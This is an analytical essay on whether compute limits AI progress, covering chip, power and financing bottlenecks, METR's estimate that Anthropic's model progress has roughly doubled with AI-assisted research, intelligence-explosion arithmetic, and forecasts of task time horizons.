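The world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. The compute used in a training run can grow faster than that if the developer gets a larger share of the world's chips, puts more of them into one run, uses them more efficiently or runs them for longer. None of these can increase forever.

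The largest training runs have had plenty of room to grow so far. At 40% utilization, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could have done about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. Grok 4's training took about 1% of that. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from that level while the world's capacity grows 2.6-fold, it will need 10% of that capacity after about three and a half years. OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers, was about 11%.

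Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for whole companies. It supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If the total instead grew 2.6-fold a year, as it has more recently, they would have all of it in less than four years, around the autumn of 2029. They can't use every AI chip in the world, so their growth would have to slow before then, or chip production would have to speed up.

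A speed-up would be extremely expensive. In 2026, AI companies and their suppliers were on course to make almost $1 trillion a year in capital investments, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share, fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year. It considers that feasible only if AI starts to make the whole economy grow much faster. But it doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly. If spending stayed flat, companies would still add chips for years, the chips would improve, and researchers could keep training new models with the compute they had.

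### Chips and memory

Epoch AI and Patel both think chip components are the most immediate limit. All three major makers of high-bandwidth memory have effectively sold out, and the shortage should last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's explorer. Spending on components by the four big chip designers rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

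Part of the recent growth in American AI compute came from redirecting the supply of high-bandwidth memory away from China. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024, just before new US export controls closed off most of that market. American designers then used nearly all the world's supply in the second half of 2025, so they can't repeat that gain.

The supply of advanced logic chips could become the next bottleneck. Rubin and other new chips use TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process, so AI will need a larger share of TSMC's most advanced production. Patel expects logic and memory to limit AI compute through 2030, according to a summary of his views, *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*.

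### Electricity

Patel is much less worried about power, which he says "will not be a problem" to scale in the United States. He expects gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades to supply another 20 GW a year. Colossus 2 partly supports his view, because it runs entirely on power from outside the public grid.

Patel's figure may cover only about a year of growth, though. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's worldwide power use in the tens of gigawatts. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while its electricity capacity tripled, so each unit of compute needed about a quarter less power. If AI now uses 30 GW worldwide and efficiency improves at that rate, 2.6-fold growth in compute would require about 29 GW of extra power in the first year. About 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The American share would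 be about 21 GW, almost exactly what Patel expects. A second year of growth at the same rate would need twice as much extra power.

### Money

The Information, in an article based on a panel discussion, describes capital rather than compute as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate from Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and puts the investment required by 2030 at almost $7 trillion. The panelists came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that need to raise a lot of money for their size, so capital may limit them sooner than the largest developers.

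Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues the opposite, using Anthropic as its example. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors still supplied nearly $50 billion in debt. About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google-designed chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of these loans if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected part. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, with similar support from Google. Forkast counts $71 billion of private credit raised for Anthropic's chips in two months.

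Epoch AI made this argument in August 2026, before AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. The fall should affect new projects more than these, because the lenders had already committed the money and are releasing it in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. But the value of a promise from Broadcom or Google depends on investors' confidence in those companies, and both are heavily exposed to AI.

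The largest cloud companies also have less of their own money to spare. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings or raise money from investors to keep expanding at the same rate. Financing was probably not the first limit on growth then, but it is the one most likely to tighten suddenly, since investors can change their minds much faster than TSMC can build a factory.

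### Local opposition

Protesters in many American communities object to data centers because of their effects on the environment, electricity prices and water supplies, and chipbriefing's *Weekly* calls the subject a major issue ahead of the November 2026 elections. Anthropic has promised to cover any increase in household electricity prices that its American data centers cause.

Opponents of Colossus's gas plant in Mississippi have sued under the Clean Air Act. The Department of Justice intervened to keep the plant running, according to Measured AI, and the government's case relies partly on the classified military work that runs on the cluster. Few data centers could expect that kind of help. Opposition can delay a site by months or years, but developers can often build elsewhere, so opposition probably raises the cost of growth more than it limits growth.

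### Training data and time

A shortage of text would gradually reduce what companies gain from larger training runs, but it would not limit how many chips they can buy. None of the forecasters here expects a text shortage to limit growth before chips, power or money do.

Companies also can't get much more compute by making training runs longer. A run that starts early has to use older chips and older methods. For a model due on a fixed date, the effective compute depends on the run's length, L, in years:

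effective compute ∝ L × G^(−L)

A training run of L years gives the largest result when L = 1 ÷ ln(G), where G is the factor by which available chips and methods together improve each year. If the biggest site grows 3.3-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient, G is about 10 and the best length is about five months. If methods instead improve tenfold a year, the best length is about three and a half months. This assumes that a developer can't add chips or change methods during a run. A developer who can do so could reasonably train for longer.

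Extending a seven-week run like Grok 4's to five months would roughly triple its compute, but xAI could make that gain only once. Tripling compute equals about eight months of growth at the trend rate of fivefold a year.

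## Does compute still set the pace once AI does AI research?

Compute still limits how fast AI improves when AI does part of the research, but AI assistants help researchers find better methods, so models can improve faster without a larger cluster. The assistants also run on chips, so a company with more compute can use more of them. The best evidence on how much progress has sped up comes from Anthropic, which seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025.

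### Chips as researchers

A developer can use its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest changes to its training methods. If the changes work, the next model is better and gives better help with the one after that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of this feedback loop, traces minor examples back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks.

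The loop weakens the brute-force argument because it speeds up software progress at fixed compute. A company with good assistants and a modest cluster might improve faster than one with poor assistants and a huge cluster. But it also strengthens the argument, because the supply of AI researchers depends on chips:

AI research labor = compute used to run the models × efficiency of the models

The biological anchors forecast assumed that a transformative model would need about 10^16 FLOP for each second of thinking at human speed. At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could perform about 6 × 10^20 FLOP per second in late November 2026, enough to run almost 60,000 such models continuously. The number might be closer to 15,000 or 20,000, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at pre-training. If better methods then halved the computation each model needed, the same cluster could run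 twice as many AI researchers.

AI researchers would have to share computing power with their own experiments. A chip that is running an AI researcher can't test that researcher's ideas at the same time, so a developer has to balance the two uses.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

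The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to that month (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled on tasks with clear specifications, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

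The evidence from public models alone is weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that it could be read as a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. But across the industry, the best public ECI scores were still rising in September at about the same rate as they had since the first reasoning models, so the doubling has so far been found only at Anthropic.

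METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. It did not find that AI had replaced Anthropic's researchers. Models working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although some researchers saw "signs of life".

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that might help competitors move faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's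 work.

### Could more compute explain the speed-up?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute, which outsiders don't have, but a rough calculation from public estimates suggests the same conclusion.

Suppose Anthropic's training compute had been growing fivefold a year and better methods added another factor of ten, so effective compute grew 50-fold. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, then for progress to be 1.9 times as fast, effective compute must grow by a factor of 50^1.9, or about 1,700, each year. If software progress stayed at tenfold a year, training compute would have to grow 170-fold. Even if it had been, and remained, only threefold, training compute would have to grow almost 60-fold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on all its compute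 is rising fourfold a year, so training compute can explain at most a small part of the acceleration.

It is harder to rule out experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips to test their ideas on. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research:

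speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also gives them K times as much experiment compute, software progress becomes K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor then accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, and so attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra compute.

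This argument is about what Anthropic should have done, and nobody outside the company has shown that it did so. Compute for experiments could explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before, and Anthropic was also short of chips to serve its customers. But in May 2026, about halfway through the year of faster progress, it began renting Colossus 1, which freed other chips for research. Musk's cluster may therefore have helped speed up AI research at a competitor.

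The split also depends partly on how the results are counted. Many of the extra experiments were worth running only because AI had written the code for them, so METR could reasonably count their results as an effect of AI. But the company would have progressed more slowly without the extra chips, which is what matters for the brute-force argument. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they allocate their compute. Regular disclosure would let outsiders see whether experiment compute had grown unusually fast.

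### Eight times the code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff each produced eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this is almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity over quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out how much faster research became. His starting point is that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026) uses this formula:

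researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, producing eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5), because they still have to decide what to test, discuss it and interpret the results. Research also needs compute for experiments, so Kwa applies Greenblatt's exponent for labor, 0.55, and gets an overall speedup of about 1.8 times (2.8^0.55).

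Kwa also gives Anthropic's code output for the two previous quarters. The same formulas suggest that AI's effect grew quickly:

| Quarter | Code per person | Researcher speed-up | Research speed at fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Early 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| Spring 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |

The low figure for late 2025 fits METR's view that something other than AI contributed to the acceleration at first. AI assistants were also probably not the main cause of the 2024 speed-up, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models.

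Kwa finds that the researcher speed-up hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time to other tasks, so they could have produced eight times the code only if AI made coding much faster. In one such case, coding is 23 times as fast and takes up 17% of their time, and the researcher speed-up is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they will have moved their time toward coding, and a smaller coding speed-up is enough to explain the same output. In one such case, coding is 4.8 times as fast and takes up 83% of their time, and the researcher speed-up is 2.91.

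The line count is a much weaker part of the argument. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the true figure could be between 1.2 and 2.6. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the researcher speed-up falls to about 2. Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa mentions METR colleagues who have used AI to build tools that diagram a project's tasks, and nobody would have bothered to write those tools by hand.

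However, the formula assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the speed-up rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for coding assistants alone is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR think he puts too much weight on one measure.

### Cotra's reading

Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast, now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic's policy sets that threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently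 meet" the threshold. The company's models may also have crossed an earlier warning threshold unnoticed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they had done so by mid-July.

Cotra then calculates how much faster the researchers must be to produce that doubling. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to be more than twice as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. With the tenfold and fivefold rates used above, it has to be 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

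Researchers are only one input to software progress. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor productivity has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes labor that is four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so productivity has to keep rising every month to maintain the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that the required increase will be about tenfold in the autumn of 2026.

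She means that AI helps as much as giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would have to coordinate and would often duplicate one another's work.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which Cotra sees as support for her estimate, but these reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey gave little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Newer models are far more useful, but the experiment shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

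A controlled comparison on a narrower question gives a smaller number. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task. It also compared one AI assistant with another, so the gain over working without AI must be larger.

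Cotra's tenfold estimate also assumes that experiment compute has grown only at its usual rate. If Anthropic increased it in step with its researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli argues, a 2.7-fold increase in both would make software progress 2.7 times as fast. To double the company's overall progress, researchers would need a speed-up of only about 2.7, plus something for ideas getting harder, which is close to Kwa's estimate. METR's result is therefore compatible with extremely powerful assistants, or with moderately powerful ones and a lot of extra compute.

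Other reactions to METR's assessment depended on what people had expected. Mowshowitz was not surprised by a doubling, but he reported that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff very unlikely.

### When progress feeds on itself

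Once AI does AI research, progress might keep accelerating even without more hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. This would require each improvement in AI to speed up research by more than enough to offset the next improvement being harder to find.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from the ideas production function and replaces human researchers with AI. Let A be the efficiency of the AI, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. If compute is fixed, the formula becomes:

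dA/dt = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Here k is a constant, and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ now describes how well researchers work in parallel. It is 1 if twice as many of them get twice as much done, and lower if they get in each other's way. The returns parameter, r, is above 1 when λ is larger than β.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.3. These values are only an illustration. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the second takes 9.7 and the third takes 7.9. If the values of λ and β are the other way round, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes longer than the last:

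| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 30 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 12 months | 9.7 months | 7.9 months | 4.7 years |

Ten doublings make the AI about 1,000 times as efficient. Below the threshold of 1, AI research assistants still speed up progress, but it doesn't keep accelerating. Above 1, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency after 5.3 years in this example. Nobody expects that to happen, because some limit that the formula leaves out, such as the minimum computation a task requires, would stop the process first. But if that limit is very far away, progress could be explosive for a long time before reaching it.

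METR's result doesn't establish which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. The rate of progress can double once because assistants became useful, then stay at the new level. To show that r is above 1, researchers would need to see progress keep accelerating while compute stayed fixed, but Anthropic's compute has been growing very fast.

### The compute-bottleneck objection

Critics of the software explosion argue that AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. O'Shei notes in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026) that a team with AI can write scripts and fix errors in hours instead of days, but still needs time on a cluster to find out whether an idea works. Faster labor then increases demand for the hardware.

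In Greenblatt's formula, a moderate compute bottleneck is enough to turn explosive progress into steady progress. With experiment compute fixed, the effect of extra labor shrinks to the power of 0.55. Using the values from the example above, r becomes 1 + (0.55 × 0.8) − 0.5, or 0.94. Ten doublings then take about 12 years instead of 4.7, and each takes slightly longer than the one before.

The compute bottleneck could also be worse than moderate. Greenblatt's formula lets labor replace compute to some extent, but one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggested that nothing can replace large experiments. If so, extra AI researchers would achieve very little without more chips.

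One answer is that the supply of hardware is growing. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula makes research inputs grow 1.6-fold a year even with no change in labor. With AI labor growing too, progress could accelerate for as long as compute kept increasing. This is a good reply to anyone who expects research to stall soon, but it abandons the claim that software alone can accelerate progress, and it means that compute still sets much of the pace.

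Another answer is that researchers can get more from the compute they have. Many important methods came from small experiments, and good AI assistants might choose better experiments or catch mistakes before a long run begins. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and the finding covers only a short period. It is also weak evidence about what would happen at fixed compute, since Anthropic is likely to keep adding chips during that year.

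### More researchers, or faster ones

A large cluster can run many copies of a model, but the copies may repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results. Ten times as many AI researchers do 6.3 times as much work if λ is 0.8, but only 3.2 times as much if λ is 0.5.

This also reduces the advantage of having the most chips. Colossus 2 has about 45% more computing capacity than the next-largest data center. If each owner used its whole site for AI researchers and their experiments, with equally good models and a λ of 0.8, the owner of Colossus 2 would do research about 35% faster than the other.

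Developers can avoid some of these losses by making their AI researchers smarter or faster instead of adding more of them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the formula above omits this option because it counts only gains in efficiency. The formula may therefore underestimate how fast AI could improve.

However, some steps have to happen in order. A model can't help build its successor until its own training is finished. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time", and shows that it changes what kind of explosion is possible. Suppose each generation takes six months, and successive generations improve efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After two years, the AI is 1,024 times as efficient. This growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency is still finite at every date, however large the later gains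 become. Efficiency can reach infinity in finite time only if the generations keep getting shorter, with their length approaching zero.

Developers can shorten a generation by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 in less than a month this way. Developers can also use a larger cluster. A training run the size of Grok 4's would have taken the original 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 about five months. Colossus 2, as it stood in June 2026, could have finished it in about two weeks.

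## How many months does extra compute save?

Ten times the compute brings a given AI capability forward by roughly 7 to 17 months, and twice the compute by two to five months. The low figures assume that methods improve at the same pace regardless of compute, and the high figures assume that compute drives all progress in methods. By the same arithmetic, Colossus could have saved xAI from a couple of months to more than a year, but it brought AI progress worldwide forward by two or three weeks at most.

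### The time-saved formula

Suppose a capability arrives when effective compute reaches T times its present level. Training compute grows at a rate c and software efficiency at a rate s. Both are natural logarithms per year, so fivefold growth is ln 5, or 1.61. The wait is:

years to wait = ln(T) ÷ (c + s)

If a developer's compute suddenly becomes k times larger and then grows at its old rate, effective compute only has to grow by a factor of T ÷ k. Subtracting the new wait from the old one gives:

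years saved = ln(k) ÷ (c + s)

T has dropped out, so the extra chips save the same number of months whether the capability was two years away or ten.

The training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If software improves threefold a year, c + s is 1.61 + 1.10, or 2.71. Doubling compute then saves 0.69 ÷ 2.71 years, or about 3 months, and a tenfold increase saves about 10 months. If software improves tenfold a year, a tenfold increase in compute saves 7 months. A lead in chips saves less time when software improves quickly, because a developer without the chips gets an equivalent improvement sooner.

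### If compute drives the software too

The formula so far lets software improve at its own pace, but new chips also run experiments. In the ideas production function with compute as its only input, multiplying compute by k eventually makes methods k^(s ÷ c) times as efficient as they would have been. Effective compute ends up k × k^(s ÷ c) times as large, and the saving becomes:

years saved in the long run = ln(k) ÷ c

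This estimate no longer depends on the rate of software progress. If compute causes all progress, a developer with ten times the usual compute is ln 10 ÷ ln 5 years, or about 17 months, ahead of where it would otherwise be. Twice the usual compute saves about 5 months.

The full saving takes time to build up because the extra experiments must first produce results. If λ, the exponent on experiment compute, is 0.5 and software normally improves threefold a year, a tenfold jump in compute saves 10 months for a capability that arrives immediately, 15 months for one that arrives a year after the jump, and 16 months for one that arrives two years after it.

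| Increase in compute | Software 10× a year regardless | Software 3× a year regardless | Software driven by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45× | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
| 2× | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 10× | 7 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| 100× | 14 months | 20 months | 34 months |

The first row is Colossus 2's lead over the next-largest data center in late November 2026. Going from 10 to 100 times the compute saves as many months as going from 1 to 10, but takes ten times as many additional chips.

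The true figure probably lies between the extremes. Many important methods came from small experiments, which favors the lower figures. But leading developers use several times as much compute for research as for final training runs, so they presumably benefit from it.

### What Colossus could have saved

This is hard to apply to Colossus because we don't know what xAI would have done without it. At the end of 2025, xAI used about 615,000 H100-equivalents, about 554,000 of them at the two Memphis sites. Without those sites or any replacement, it would have had a tenth as much compute. More realistically, it would have rented chips from another company, perhaps enough to reach half its actual compute.

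For the world, the comparison is with about 38 million H100-equivalents running in late November 2026, of which Colossus had about 1.75 million. The world's capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, so the last two rows of this table use that rate instead of fivefold. All the figures are illustrations:

| Case | k | Software 10× a year | Software 3× a year | Software driven by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
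| xAI, with nothing in place of Colossus | 10 | 7 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| xAI, with half as much compute from elsewhere | 2 | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| World, if every Colossus chip was extra | 1.05 | 5 days | 8 days | 18 days |
| World, if one chip in ten was extra | 1.005 | under a day | under a day | 2 days |

The 17-month figure is too high for a single company. xAI also learned from other companies' methods, so it would still have made some software progress without most of its own experiments. As a rough check on the lower figures, Grok 3's tenfold increase in compute seems to have moved xAI five or six months closer to the frontier, somewhat less than the 7 months in the first column.

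The figures for the world could be too low if progress depends on the best developer's compute rather than the total. But xAI has not been the best developer, so on that view its chips matter mainly when it rents them to one that is. Anthropic's lease covers chips equal to 43% of what the company used at the end of 2025. By these formulas, a 43% increase saves one to three months. That is an upper limit, because Anthropic would otherwise have rented some of that capacity elsewhere and uses much of it to serve customers.

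A lead in chips also produces a smaller lead in capability. In June 2026, Colossus 2 was about three months ahead of the trend for the largest single site, which grows 3.3-fold a year. If software improves independently of the extra chips, that lead is worth only 1 to 1.5 months of progress, because better methods would have produced most of the same gain in the meantime.

### A jump or a change in growth

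The formula holds only if compute stays k times above its old path. A company that builds one exceptional cluster and then waits for the trend to catch up saves time only on capabilities that arrive before then. To keep the saving, it has to make every later cluster k times larger than planned as well.

A lasting change in the growth rate works differently, because its effect keeps accumulating. The example below starts with compute growing fivefold a year and software threefold. In the slowdown, compute grows only 2.6-fold, as the world's total capacity does now:

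| Effective compute needed | Old rates | Tenfold jump in compute | Only compute slows | Software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 1,000,000× | 5.1 years | 4.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.6 years |

The jump saves 10 months in both rows. If software is unaffected, the slowdown adds 10 months in the first row and 20 in the second. If software slows too, it adds 21 and 42 months. So for a distant capability, the industry's ability to keep expanding its supply of chips matters far more than one company's record-breaking site.

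### The slowdown forecast

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. They started from two facts about OpenAI up to 2025: the time horizons of its models grew at a steady rate, and so did its research and training compute. If compute drives software progress, effective compute grew steadily as well. The horizon must then have risen by the same percentage for each percentage increase in effective compute, which mathematicians call a power law. This gives a simple rule:

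future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here is on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

To estimate future compute, they took OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at nearly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. After 2030, it keeps growing at the slower rate.

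As a result, models reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, they reach the one-month horizon seven years later than the trend implies. This delay is longer because models reach a given horizon later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the wait falls in the slow period. Longer horizons are delayed more for the same reason.

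The model assumes that only compute drives software progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. It also assumes that companies split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions and turn new compute into better models without delay. The paper's comparison within model families roughly supported the power law, but the forecast depends on it holding at scales nobody had reached in 2025. The paper describes the forecast as mainly illustrative.

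### What happened to time horizons in 2026

By early 2026, the horizon was growing faster than the rule predicts. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend that January with more long tasks. The 50% horizon had doubled every 196.5 days on average since 2019, almost the same as in the earlier version, but every 130.8 days since 2023. Those rates correspond to 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth a year. For compute to explain the difference, its doubling time would also have had to fall by about a third, but growth in training compute did not speed up.

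The models released next were also ahead of the old trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that when she made her forecasts in January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and her median forecast was 24. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, an increase that would have taken about eight months on the old trend.

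But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end is slightly below the old trend. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and it had only guessed how long some of those would take people. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

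Since then, METR's evidence has been less exact. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. It judged the model roughly on trend and probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) later found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

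A one-month horizon is about 170 working hours, 14 times Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Reaching it takes 3.8 doublings, which gives a date of mid-2027 at the faster rate and early 2028 at the slower one. Even the low end of the Opus 4.6 interval, combined with the slower rate, gives late 2028. The 2033 date now looks much too late, mostly because models may reach a one-month horizon before the projected slowdown in compute has much effect.

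The forecast's most important prediction for the brute-force argument is that the time horizon will grow more slowly once growth in OpenAI's compute slows. That is still untested, because the compute slowdown has not happened yet. The horizon's faster growth so far shows only that something else has been helping. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that this was the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning. AI assistance with research is another possible cause, but the forecast excludes it by assumption.

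### Can the horizon bear this much weight?

Two recent reanalyses suggest that the growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the faster growth rate, this would shift the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon by about five months.

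*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a problem for the power law. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to compute may have happened because horizons were easy to extend in this range. This can't explain the fast growth of early 2026, because the best models' horizons had passed 30 minutes by then.

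A one-month horizon also doesn't mean AI can do a month of anyone's job. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and the human times come from people who are new to the project. An experienced employee would often finish the same work sooner.

### Compute in the AI Futures Model

Other forecasters try to predict when AI will take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, released a new forecasting model in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

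This model uses compute in two ways. Training compute is part of effective compute, which determines how much of the coding AI can do. Experiment compute and research labor together determine how fast software improves, and neither can fully replace the other. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has also simulated the leading developer's training run, because a company has to train an AI system before it benefits from better methods. This makes the model more useful for testing policies that restrict compute.

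The group's median dates for the Automated Coder have moved a long way in a year:

| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Hardly any of this movement came from compute. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Opus 4.6 and lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. In August the model still used the compute projections from December 2025, though Halstead by then expected more data center spending.

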